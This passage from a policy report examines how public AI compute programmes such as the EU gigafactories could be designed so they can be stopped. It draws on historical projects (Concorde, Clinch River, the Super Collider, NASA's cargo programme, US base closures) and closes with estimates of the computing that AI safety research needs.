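The regulation requires the agreement for each site to cover phasing out "where appropriate", but does not define the conditions. Neither the regulation nor the June briefing gives a notice period, a termination payment or a level of use below which the public buyers could leave. In the briefing, EuroHPC mentioned termination only to say that EU courts would settle disputes about it. The detailed terms belong in the model contract attached to the tender.

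Even under a contract with no exit, the public buyers could owe no more than the rest of the first purchase, which is at most €400 million for a large site and €200 million for a medium one. Britain had no such limit when it wanted to leave Concorde. The EU can also decline to buy more when the first five years end.

The regulation requires the company hosting a gigafactory to send EuroHPC's governing board an audit report by 31 January each year, along with data on how people used the EU's share of the computing time. The public governance body, with members from the Commission and the countries that contribute money, will monitor the site's finances and the types of user. Changes of control and major financial restructuring need its approval. The regulation does not require either body to publish what it learns, so outsiders may not be able to tell how heavily a site is used.

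The gigafactories come with few safety conditions. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform promises that AI developed in them will follow EU standards on safety and ethics. In practice, operators must comply with existing law, including the EU's AI Act. The Act already requires companies that sell the most powerful models in the EU to test them for serious risks, wherever they trained them, and the gigafactories add no further testing duty. Their user screening covers security threats from foreign customers but not what a model might be able to do.

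Bidders can earn at most 6 of the 100 quality points for service quality, which includes user support as well as security and trustworthiness. The regulation reserves no public computing hours for safety research, though EuroHPC's governing board could reserve some under its power to set access rules for projects it considers strategic.

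## What the cases share and how AI compute differs

This table compares the costs of the seven cases and the attempts to stop them, with the two supersonic airliners on separate rows. Costs are not adjusted for inflation, and most of the final figures are estimates for projects that were never finished.

| Project | Cost at approval | Latest or final cost | Who bore overruns | First serious attempt to stop | What ended or saved it |
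|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River | $699 million (1972) | $4 billion | US government | Carter, 1977 | Senate vote, 1983 |
| Concorde | £150–170 million (1962) | £1,154 million | British and French governments | Britain, 1964 | The treaty and French support saved it |
| American SST | $750 million federal share (1963) | $1.3 billion federal share | Mostly companies at first, later mostly the government | White House reviews, 1969 | Votes in Congress, 1971 |
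| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | $20 billion, then up to $88 billion (1980) | $740 million promised by 1984 | Companies and the government | Congress cut its funds, 1984 | Cheap oil and a law of 1985 |
| Super Collider | $5.3 billion (1987) | $11.4–12.9 billion | US government | House vote, 1992 | House vote, 1993 |
| FutureGen 2.0 | $1.3 billion (2010) | $1.65 billion | Mostly the US government | First FutureGen cancelled, 2008 | Spending deadline, 2015 |
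| Edinburgh supercomputer | About £800 million (2023) | Up to £750 million for its replacement | British government | Ministers cancelled it, 2024 | Ministers revived it, 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion, a third of it public (2026) | No contracts yet | The companies | None | Undecided |

The Super Collider lasted sixteen months after the first serious attempt to stop it, and Clinch River lasted six and a half years. Cost growth does not explain the difference, because Clinch River's estimate had nearly tripled when Carter tried to stop it, while the collider's had risen by about 55 per cent when the House first voted against it.

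### Cohen and Noll's explanation

The best-known theory of why such projects survive comes from *The Technology Pork Barrel*, in which Cohen and colleagues studied six federal programmes: the SST, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians steer to their own districts.

In Michaud's *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times interview, Linda Cohen said that only the satellites had repaid their cost. She called solar cells a technical success without much of an industry, and the other four cases failures. She argued that a government can reasonably pay to find out whether a technology works, but should rearrange the programme if the technology seems not to work. She called the four cases failures because the government had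 not done this, not because they had lost money.

The verdict on solar cells was premature. China alone exported 68 gigawatts of solar panels in March 2026, more than Spain's installed solar capacity (Ma 2026, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*). How much of that industry grew out of the American programme is a separate question, but a judgement made ten or fifteen years after a programme starts can miss most of its benefits.

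As The American Prospect summarises Cohen and Noll, arguments about costs and benefits carry the most weight before construction, when a project's supporters can offer only forecasts of jobs. Once construction starts, cancelling the project would put people out of work, while the losses from continuing are spread so thinly that few people will fight over them. At $4 billion, Clinch River would have cost about $17 for each American.

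Bad news also tends to come after the state has committed to a project. *The Politics of Space*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls deliberate understatement of costs "buying in" and blames it for the space shuttle's unrealistic promises. Researchers have their own reason to favour large projects. Cohen said small projects are easy to cut, so people make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right".

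Cohen and Noll expected government technology projects to be "susceptible to performance underruns and cost overruns" (quoted in Bergman, Krupnick and colleagues, 2023, *Decisionmaking for Demonstration Projects*). Cost overruns can also harm other research. Cohen said that Clinch River's rising cost led the government to cut back smaller studies of breeder technology, and that NASA paid for the shuttle's overruns with money from space science.

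### Testing the theory against the cases

Clinch River and Concorde fit the claim about jobs well. Protecting their contractors and workers became the main argument for continuing. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation also fits, because it had started few plants and so had few defenders.

Spreading contracts widely did not save the Super Collider, which Congress cancelled although its laboratory had placed orders in 46 states. Most districts received little, so the approach seems to protect a project only if each district receives enough to matter.

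The carbon capture plants are a different exception. Four never reached construction, so few jobs depended on them, but senior Department of Energy officials kept relaxing the rules that should have ended them. The pressure came largely from inside the department, which wanted the programme to succeed and could not keep unspent money. Cohen and Noll wrote mainly about legislators, but an agency can also lobby for a project. ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap* (2017), which summarises a review of the Obama administration's energy demonstrations, concludes that survival through pork-barrel politics is "not inevitable" but remains a real possibility for large projects.

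Governments also cancel projects too early. According to Teich in *Federal Support of Applied Research*, the Reagan administration cut many of the energy demonstrations it inherited from Carter before anyone could assess them. Teich thought most had never had a chance to succeed or fail on technical grounds. Cohen also observed that when oil became cheap, politicians lost interest in alternative energy, and good projects lost their funding along with bad ones.

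The idea that nobody fights over scattered losses needs the most correction. In all three projects that Congress ended by direct vote, opponents found people who cared about those losses. Homeowners feared the SST's sonic booms, environmentalists joined budget conservatives against Clinch River, and many of the collider's opponents had won their seats by promising to cut spending.

Cohen and Noll (1995) warned in *Privatizing Public Research* that successful technology projects create losers as well as winners, and that the losers may be powerful. A public AI service cheap enough to attract start-ups would take customers from private cloud companies, which would then have a reason to lobby against it.

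Bad news often arrived early but stayed with insiders. Aircraft makers doubted the SST's prospects almost as soon as Kennedy announced it, and the Department of Energy's own estimators thought the collider would cost far more than the department told Congress. At Clinch River the public knew too, but work continued for eight years after the case for a commercial breeder collapsed, which Cohen dated to about 1975.

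In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten suggests why news of failure does not spread. Politicians who use technology money to reward their constituents may object to evaluations that would expose this, and managers fear that opponents will use one failed project to condemn a whole programme.

### The objection about studying failures

A collection of famous failures cannot show how often public projects fail, and larger samples are better for that. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2021) describes a sample by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, with cost and benefit data on 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. The investments cover eight types of project, from bridges to power plants, and generally had higher costs and lower benefits than planners forecast. None of the eight types is computing, so the sample is weak evidence of how large an AI centre's overrun is likely to be.

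The cases are better evidence of how projects survive after the reasons for them have gone, though on this question the selection probably errs in the other direction. Most of the older projects were cancelled, and a list of cancelled projects leaves out those with the strongest political protection, such as the space shuttle, because governments finished them. The typical weak project may therefore be harder to stop than these were.

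NASA's successful communications satellite programme also helps to show what the failed projects lacked. NASA tested the satellites one at a time, and each was a small purchase, so NASA could absorb a failure and learn from it. It lost contact with Syncom 1 in February 1963 and five months later launched Syncom 2, which worked. Telephone companies already had customers for long-distance calls, whereas the SST, the breeder and the synthetic fuel plants all needed markets that existed only in forecasts.

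Gradual growth seems to matter in other fields as well. *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) examines 511 large demonstration projects because private companies underinvest in them and governments have a poor record of running them, which leaves policymakers with a dilemma. Bergman and colleagues report from this work that the nuclear industry needed about 15 years of demonstrations to reach small commercial plants and another ten to reach large ones.

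### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners' ignorance could be useful. In 1967 he described a "hiding hand" that conceals a project's difficulties from the people who start it. They take on work they would otherwise have refused, get stuck with it, and sometimes discover that they can solve the problems. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The bamboo it relied on flowered and died soon after the mill opened, and the managers found other sources, which left the mill less dependent on any one of them.

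Hirschman accepted that planners could not rely on this for every project. The difficulties have to be ones that some creative effort can overcome, as Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) explains.

Flyvbjerg tested the idea against his own data and rejected it. If Hirschman were right, unexpected benefits would usually outweigh unexpected costs, but the average project had higher costs and lower benefits than its planners expected. Flyvbjerg also noted that some large projects had finished on time and on budget, and argued that governments should choose projects like those instead of hoping that unexpected benefits will make up for overruns. A critic replied that Flyvbjerg had tested a caricature of the idea, because his narrow measures miss projects that are badly managed but worth having.

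The critic is right that some overspent projects, such as the Sydney Opera House, turn out to be worthwhile. But a funder has to decide before it knows which ones will, so the average is the better guide.

The cases also suggest that Hirschman's argument applies when the people running a project can solve the problems it meets. CERN's engineers could solve the problems of building a collider, and physicists wanted the results regardless of the price of oil. The Clinch River reactor depended on uranium becoming scarce and utilities ordering breeders, and its staff could bring about neither. A public computer is somewhere in between, because its managers can look for new users but cannot control what rival machines cost.

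### Delay and ageing chips

A delay costs a computing centre more than it costs most infrastructure because its chips lose value within a few years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a privately owned 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States. A one-year delay reduces its lifetime value by about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. Most of the loss from delay comes from late revenue, since owners usually install the chips last and have invested little before then.

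The loss would be much larger if the chips arrived before the building was ready. If a government buys $500 million of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and the building opens a year late, it loses $100 million before the chips are used. Clinch River's managers ordered much of the reactor equipment before they had permission to prepare the site, but those parts, unlike AI chips, could be stored for years without becoming obsolete.

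Even an AI computing centre completed on time soon accounts for a small share of total capacity. China's AI computing capacity grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to official figures reported in Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). A centre that held 1 per cent of the country's capacity at the start of that year and did not expand would have held about 0.4 per cent at the end.

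Because chips age quickly, a computing centre is easier to stop than a reactor. A reactor's owner plans to run it for decades, while a computing centre's owner has to decide every few years whether to buy new chips. If the centre has disappointed, its owner can let the old chips wear out without replacing them. The argument that stopping would waste past spending also weakens every year as the chips lose value.

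### Japan's Fifth Generation project

A government can also choose hardware that the rest of the industry overtakes. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 to build machines that could reason, which it expected to require a new design. Ordinary computers carry out a list of instructions, but the project's researchers wrote programs as sets of logical statements and built special parallel computers to draw inferences from them. The ministry spent about $400 million over ten years.

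The researchers built the machines, the largest with several hundred processors. Meanwhile, companies around the world were making ordinary processors faster every year for a mass market. By 1992 a general-purpose workstation was a better buy for most purposes, few customers wanted the special machines, and the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free. The researchers then spent a two-year follow-up project adapting that software to ordinary computers.

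The Japanese project largely kept to its fixed term, so it was not a case of pork-barrel spending, and it trained many Japanese computer scientists. Its mistake was to commit to one design for ten years in a field where the alternatives improved every year. A government can avoid that mistake by buying widely used chips, as Britain did for Isambard-AI, and by choosing them as late as it can. But a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may deliberately buy less popular chips, and China's experience shows that this can have drawbacks.

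### Idle data centres in China

An idle computer, unlike an unwanted reactor, can be used by somebody else. China's Eastern Data, Western Computing plan is a test of how far that helps. The central government launched it in 2022 to move data centres to western provinces with cheap wind and solar power. State investment reached 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024, roughly ten times the 2023 figure, according to a Reuters report that Developing Telecoms summarises. More than 100 projects were cancelled that year, and some centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

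In March 2025 AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeated Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure became famous, but it is a poor guide. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that such estimates mix AI centres with ordinary data centres, and distinguishes five measures of use:

- whether the racks contain any equipment
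- whether the equipment is switched on
- how hard the chips are working
- how much of that work advances the training of a model
- whether the computing brings in orders and cash

Measures of use can differ greatly for the same site. One western AI centre built for 1,000 chips had less than half its rack space filled, and its installed servers ran at under 30 per cent of capacity. The centre was therefore using less than 15 per cent of its planned capacity.

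Newer national figures are less extreme but still poor. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a government research institute's estimate that users took 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion GPU hours available in 2025, or 37 per cent. The estimate probably omits much of the country's capacity, because 3.8 billion hours equal about 430,000 chips running all year, and each chip would have to be more than twice as powerful as an Nvidia H100 to match the official national total. The missing chips may well include those that the large technology companies run for themselves, which are much busier. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any card in its cloud servers is idle.

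Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), who tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, the telecoms manager Zheng Zheng gave three reasons for the mismatch (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026): training needs large clusters while running a finished model needs small ones, demand varies through the day, and the places with cheap power have few customers.

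Reuters sources said in July 2025 that the government was planning a national cloud service to sell the surplus (Malay Mail, 2025). Tom's Hardware expected technical trouble because the centres use different hardware and are often far from their customers. A year later, Liang still found advanced chips scarce and weaker ones underused, partly because of incompatible software (*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, 2026). A computer can therefore find new users only if their programs run on it, and a large cluster with slow connections may be useless for training. Guancha gives the example of a badly networked cluster of 1,000 chips that does less than a well-tuned one of 200.

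The Chinese boom also supports Cohen and Noll's argument, with local officials in place of legislators. Superiors judge these officials on the money invested and the number of racks, according to 赛格大道, while companies care about the cost of an hour of computing. Officials can therefore succeed in their superiors' eyes even if the buildings they open stay empty. Local investment companies that are already deep in debt often bear the cost.

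Beijing has tried to restrain the building of AI centres. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that it wants every centre to run at 60 per cent of capacity or more, and has said that cities whose existing centres run below 50 per cent should not build new large ones. Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power. Yet by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI centres in use and almost 400 under construction or planned.

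### Market prices and buying in batches

Congress had no market price to compare with the cost of the Super Collider, because no one sells collisions at 40 trillion electron volts. Companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and a price index for Chinese GPU rental appeared at the Shanghai conference. A government can use these prices to check whether its own centre costs more than renting would.

The price comparison works only between similar services. A GPU hour on a well-connected cluster is worth more to someone training a large model than an hour on the same chip by itself. Market prices also leave out the public value of the research. A clear market price does not guarantee a quick decision either. Synthetic fuel could be compared with oil on price, but oil prices had been falling for several years when Congress abolished the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

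Computing capacity can also be bought in small units. Unlike a half-built collider, half the planned chips can do roughly half the planned work on many tasks. A government can buy 5,000 chips, see who uses them and then order newer ones. Experience with carbon capture supports starting small. A study cited by Bergman and colleagues found that each additional million tonnes of annual capacity raised a project's risk of failure by nearly half.

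Buying in batches has limits too. The building and grid connection have to be large enough for the final system from the start, and training the largest models needs many similar chips in one place. A small first batch may also attract few users because it is small, which would make demand for a larger one look weaker than it is.

### When demand outruns supply

Demand collapsed or never appeared for several of the older projects, whereas AI computing may have too little supply. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast that suppliers will be able to meet 71 per cent of world demand for AI computing in 2027, down from 79 per cent in 2024 (Zhao, 2026, *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*). A Tencent executive told the Shanghai conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

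Both Inspur and Tencent profit when customers expect a shortage. Inspur's own research institute estimates that China's AI centres use only about 30 per cent of their capacity, so a worldwide shortage would not guarantee users for any particular centre. Forecasters in the early 1970s were equally sure that the United States would need 1,200 large reactors. Purchases are better evidence of demand than forecasts, and the same Tencent executive said that rentals of computing power in early 2026 were 62 per cent higher than a year before.

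If the shortage is real, cancelling too quickly also does harm, as Britain may find when its old national supercomputer closes a year before the new one starts. A shortage does not by itself justify subsidies, though, because high prices already give companies a reason to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry. On that reasoning, public money would do more good helping researchers and public bodies that cannot afford the high prices than funding facilities that companies would have built anyway.

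## Rules that let a programme be stopped

Governments rarely plan the end of a project when they start it. Britain signed the Concorde treaty without an exit clause, and Congress cancelled the Super Collider before anyone had a firm estimate of the cost of cancelling. A government starting a public compute programme can prepare better by releasing the money in stages, writing down what would make it stop the programme, giving that decision to someone other than the promoter, setting an end date that only a new vote can extend, capping what the public can lose, agreeing the terms of leaving, and setting aside money for closing down.

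### Money in stages

An invented example shows how much a stage gate can be worth. A government is considering a computing centre that costs €4 billion and would yield benefits worth €6 billion if demand is strong or €1.5 billion if it is weak. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average benefit is €3.75 billion. That is €0.25 billion less than the cost, so the government should not buy the centre.

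Suppose that instead of spending €4 billion at once, the government can spend €1 billion on a first phase that reveals demand, and then €3.3 billion on the rest. Buying in two parts costs €0.3 billion more in total, but if demand proves weak, the government can stop after the first phase and keep a small centre that yields €0.4 billion.

| Plan (billions of euros) | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
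|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything at once | 6 − 4 = +2 | 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 | −0.25 |
| Two phases, stop if demand is weak | 6 − 4.3 = +1.7 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | +0.55 |
| Two phases, never stop | 6 − 4.3 = +1.7 | 1.5 − 4.3 = −2.8 | −0.55 |

The same two-phase plan gains €0.55 billion if the government stops at the gate when demand is weak, and loses €0.55 billion if it does not. If q is the probability that the government stops in that case, the plan is worth −0.55 + 1.1q billion euros on average, so it breaks even at q = 0.5. When q is between about 0.27 and 0.5, buying in stages is better than buying everything at once but worse than not buying at all.

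Stopping also costs money. If closing the small centre costs an extra amount t, the plan's average value falls by half of t, because the government pays t only when demand is weak. If t is more than €1.1 billion, the plan is not worth starting, even with a gate that always works.

Nobody can measure q in advance, but the carbon capture programme suggests that it can be low, because its leaders changed the terms when projects missed their milestones. The example also assumes that the first phase gives a clear answer, which a centre open for only a few months may not do. Most of the other provisions make a government more likely to use the gate or reduce the cost of stopping.

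### Stop rules and NASA's cargo programme

A usable stop rule contains a measure, a threshold, a date and a consequence. In 1963 Kennedy warned of things that might go wrong with the supersonic airliner but set no thresholds. NASA did better in 2006, when it sought a new way to supply the International Space Station.

NASA planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010. Its administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside a fixed $500 million over five years to help private companies develop cargo spacecraft. According to NASA's own history of the programme, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, NASA would not own the spacecraft but could buy deliveries later under separate contracts. Each company agreed a list of milestones, about one every three months, with a fixed payment for each. NASA paid only when the company completed the milestone, and the company covered any overrun.

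The companies also had to raise private money, and some early milestones required them to prove they had done so. NASA could therefore end its agreement with a company that could not pay its share before spending much on it.

Twenty companies sent proposals, and in August 2006 NASA promised up to $278 million to SpaceX, which then had fewer than 100 employees, and up to $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler. The stop rule let NASA take a risk on Rocketplane Kistler that it might otherwise have refused. Officials knew that the company might not find enough money, and the designer of its reusable rocket had filed for bankruptcy protection in 2003 with more than $600 million of debt. But the rocket was well advanced, and the selecting official, Scott Horowitz, said the financial milestones had contributed to his decision.

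Rocketplane Kistler completed its first two technical milestones on time. Its fundraising went worse:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | $40 million due; the company needed 30 more days |
| February 2007 | $120 million due; NASA merged this with a later target into one of $500 million, due in May |
| May 2007 | The company missed the target; NASA gave it until July |
| July 2007 | The company had found $300 million |
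| 7 September 2007 | NASA gave 30 days' notice |
| 18 October 2007 | NASA ended the agreement |
| 22 October 2007 | NASA opened a new competition for the remaining money |
| February 2008 | NASA promised $170 million to Orbital Sciences |

NASA had paid Rocketplane Kistler $32.1 million, less than a sixth of what it had promised. By then, SpaceX had completed six milestones and earned $95 million, according to *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement*.

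NASA relaxed the fundraising deadlines three times, which was not especially strict. But because it paid for a milestone only after the company had met it, an extension lost NASA time rather than money. The Department of Energy's managers, by contrast, kept paying for coal projects that were behind schedule.

NASA's managers could also keep the money in the programme and give it to a better company, whereas an energy official who refused a late coal project sent the funds back to the Treasury. Thirteen companies applied for NASA's money within a month, and the agency chose one that already had the cash it needed. Keeping the money was probably as important as the rule itself, because managers could end one agreement without admitting that the whole programme had failed.

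Rocketplane Kistler blamed NASA for its difficulties. It said that investors had wanted a guaranteed contract for later deliveries, and that NASA had scared them in April 2007 by extending its arrangement with the Russian space agency for $719 million. The American mortgage crisis then made money harder to find. The company asked GAO to block the new competition, but GAO refused in January 2008. The company may well have been right about why investors stayed away. But the milestone depended only on whether it had the money, so NASA did not have to decide who was at fault.

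SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the station in May 2012, and Orbital completed its agreement the following year. SpaceX finished more than two and a half years late. NASA could have ended SpaceX's agreement too, but judged that the company was making technical progress. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed the programme, said new rockets take on average at least 27 months longer than their builders expect. A rule that ended every late project automatically would have ended this one, so some discretion is useful, but the Department of Energy's leaders abused theirs. Programmes could guard against this by requiring managers to publish each waiver with their reasons and the new deadline.

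Paying only for results reduced NASA's control. The House Science Committee complained in a briefing paper (2011) that the government had little influence over the companies, and NASA officials told the committee's staff that they had received less detail than they expected.

A compute programme can copy the milestones for construction, because a machine either passes its acceptance test or does not, but use is harder to judge. A government could set a rule that it will order no more chips if researchers use less than half of the available hours in two successive half-years. Beijing's 50 per cent threshold for new data centres works similarly. But the managers of a free service can fill idle hours with almost anything, so the rule should count only hours spent on work that passed a review.

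### Somebody other than the promoter

Horowitz both chose Rocketplane Kistler and dropped it, so a promoter can sometimes decide to stop a project. Legislators find this much harder when they have to close something in their own district.

American military bases were the extreme case. After the Defense Department closed many bases in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 that required long assessments before any large closure. Opponents could challenge the assessments in court, and major closures stopped. In 1988 Congress tried another method, which it used again in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) describes the version that became standard:

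1. The defense secretary proposes a list of bases to close or reorganise, using published criteria and data that GAO has checked.
2. An independent commission holds public hearings, visits bases and may change the list.
3. The president accepts the whole list or returns it to the commission.
4. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list. If it does nothing, the closures go ahead.
5. The department must begin within two years and finish within six.

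The base-closure process made it harder for members of Congress to save local bases, so closures did not depend on legislators being braver. Under ordinary rules, a member can save a local base by trading votes with colleagues who want to save theirs. Under this process, a member could save one base only by persuading Congress to keep every base on the list, and most members had no base on it. Special rules also fixed the wording of the resolution to reject the list, banned amendments and limited debate (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The resolution needed the president's signature or a two-thirds majority, and the president had already accepted the list. In September 2005, Representative Ray LaHood of Illinois introduced a resolution to reject that year's list. The House Armed Services Committee advised the House against it, and the closures went ahead.

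*Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025) reports that each BRAC round removed on average about 5 per cent of the Defense Department's infrastructure, measured by replacement cost. The department claims savings of $12 billion a year, but GAO concluded in 2022 that the estimates were probably no longer valid.

The independent commissions did not prevent optimism bias either. The estimated cost of carrying out the 2005 round rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mainly because the department added construction. A later assistant secretary of defense said that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its facilities. The commission could judge which bases to close, but had no control over what the department then built.

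This method suits a government with many computing sites. A commission could examine how much researchers use each one, then give the legislature a single list of sites to close, merge or re-equip. It would work less well for the European Union's planned gigafactories, because the list would be very short and each host country would have a large stake in it. A country with one national machine has no need for a list, but it can still make stopping the default, so that funding for new chips ends unless the legislature votes to continue it after hearing from someone who does not run the machine.

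### An end date

An end date means that a programme's supporters have to win a vote to continue it, rather than its opponents having to win one to stop it.

FutureGen's spending deadline had this effect, but it also pushed officials to sign and spend hastily. A better rule would set an end date for the government's authority to buy new equipment. If a computing centre opens in 2028 and its chips last about five years, that authority might expire in 2033, when stopping would waste little. The agency should be able to move unspent money to other research, as NASA's managers could move theirs to another company.

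The vote also has to come early enough for researchers to make other arrangements. If the legislature waits until the chips are worn out, even a decision to continue could leave a gap like the one Britain expects between its old and new national supercomputers.

End dates can remove good programmes as easily as bad ones, because legislators who dislike a programme need only do nothing. The authority to hold rounds of US military base closures expired in April 2006. The Defense Department asked for another round in each of its budgets for 2013 to 2018, and Congress declined every time. In 2017 the department still thought that about a fifth of its infrastructure was unnecessary, although the Government Accountability Office found its method unreliable.

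### A cap on public liability

A cap limits the public loss when every other rule fails. It must apply to the government's share, as it did in the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's contracts, rather than to the private share, as it did at Clinch River.

A government can end up raising even a clear spending cap once it depends on the project. NASA's $500 million was supposed to be final. But by 2010 the shuttle was close to retirement and President Obama had announced that he was cancelling the rocket programme that might have replaced it, so the space station needed the two companies. Congress added $300 million, an increase of 60 per cent. The money paid for real work, including tests that SpaceX had proposed in 2006 and NASA had removed to save money. But NASA was in a much weaker position to refuse than it had been with Rocketplane Kistler in 2007, when the shuttle was still flying.

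A compute programme can avoid some of that dependence by keeping a second supplier or a contract for commercial cloud time. It should also state its spending cap as a sum of money. A promise to buy 10 million GPU hours at €2 each costs at most €20 million, while a promise to cover whatever a centre loses has no limit. The cap should include loans from state banks, which ministers may not count as spending.

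### Exit terms that investors can accept

Companies may refuse to build for a government that can easily cancel, or may charge more. If a builder sees a 10 per cent chance of losing €200 million because the government cancels, it will want to charge about €20 million more. Foreign partners may also hesitate to commit money to a project that a new parliament could cancel.

Exit terms can deter investors, as South Korea found when it sought partners for its National AI Computing Center. The first tender closed on 30 May 2025 without a bid, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Project Fails to Attract Bidders in First Tender*. The science ministry reopened it on 2 June with the same requirements, and again nobody applied.

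The public side was to own 51 per cent of the company that ran the centre and contribute up to 200 billion won (about $140 million). The private partners had to put in a similar amount by 2030. The public side also had a put option, which let it make its partners buy its stake, with interest, when the company closed. If the centre failed completely, the partners could therefore lose about 400 billion won plus interest, though they had invested only about 200 billion. One industry source quoted by Bizhankook objected that the companies would carry this burden while the government, as majority owner, controlled the operation.

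This exit clause was very good for taxpayers, because the public side would get its money back even if the project failed badly, but for the same reason no company would sign it.

In September 2025 the ministry offered new terms, which Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* sets out:

| | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
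| Public stake | 51% | Below 30% |
| Private partners must buy back the public stake | Yes | No |
| South Korean AI chips | 50% by 2030 | No quota |
| Tax credit for investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The government also promised to use the centre for its own AI projects. A consortium led by Samsung SDS was the only bidder (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea $1.4bn AI compute project set to make progress*). The joint company started on 10 June 2026 and broke ground on 3 August (안, 2026, *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*). It plans to have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 (서, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*).

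The ministry changed so much at once that nobody can say which concession mattered most, and with a single bidder it had little to choose from. Korean newspapers reported complaints about paying for the government's exit, public control and uncertain demand, but not about the government being able to stop the programme.

The concessions also moved the public risk instead of removing it. The government will now invest only 80 billion won by 2030, about 3 per cent of a total cost of up to 2.5 trillion won, but two state-owned banks will match the private investment, and one of them can lend up to 2.5 trillion won. If the centre fails, the public could lose far more through the banks than through the government's own stake, much as the American government did at Great Plains.

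NASA's agreements offered investors more certainty. American government contracts often let the government leave for any reason, but NASA gave up that right to encourage private investment. It could leave only if both sides agreed, if the company missed its milestones, or for reasons beyond NASA's control, such as Congress refusing the money. Lindenmoyer recalled that "companies loved this". Companies can accept a termination rule that depends on their own performance because they can estimate the risk.

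However, NASA could not have left simply because it no longer needed the service. Public compute programmes should therefore include weak demand among the agreed reasons for leaving, and fix a price for leaving for any other reason. Suppose a company buys €400 million of chips for a government and expects them to last five years. The contract could let the government leave at any time by paying for the unused life of the chips, minus whatever the company earns by renting them to somebody else. Before that deduction, the government would owe €240 million after two years and €80 million after four. The company would recover the cost of the chips, and ministers would know in advance the most they would have to pay to leave.

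Agreeing exit terms in advance can also reassure foreign partners. A set notice period and payment would have spared Britain the argument over what it would owe France if it left Concorde. Members of an international computing project have more to fear from a sudden withdrawal than from a clause that sets out how much warning and money they would get.

### Paying for the closure

A government that has not set aside money to close a project has to find that money just when it wants to cut spending. It may also believe supporters who say that stopping costs as much as finishing, as some members of Congress did about the supersonic airliner.

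The base closures had a dedicated account, which Congress still pays into because the government has to clean up polluted land and look after empty sites. By 2020 the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion, about 50 per cent more than the commissions' estimate of $43 billion, partly because the department had not fully counted the pollution. In 2023 it was still disposing of land at 42 bases.

A computing centre leaves no contaminated soil, and somebody else can use its building and grid connection. Its closure plan would cover supplier contracts, redundancy pay, the resale of chips and a few months for researchers to finish their work and move their data. The managers should update the estimated cost of closure every year and publish it beside the cost to complete, because ministers need both numbers to decide whether to continue. The money for closure should be held in an account reserved for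 that purpose, or the managers may spend it on the first overrun.

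## Turning public compute toward safety

A government can find a new use for a disappointing computing centre instead of closing it, because the same chips can run many kinds of program. One possible use is AI safety research, which tries to find out whether AI systems could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely.

### How much computing safety research needs

Some safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities by giving them tasks such as breaking into a computer. They repeat each task many times because the model does not always succeed. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and the model attempts each one ten times, producing 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. That makes 10 billion tokens. If one GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second, the whole test takes about 2,800 GPU hours.

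Studying a model's internals can take much more computing. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate patterns, some of which match recognisable ideas. They used about 6 × 10²² calculations, more than a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and often manages 40 per cent of that in large jobs, so the work would take roughly 44,000 GPU hours.

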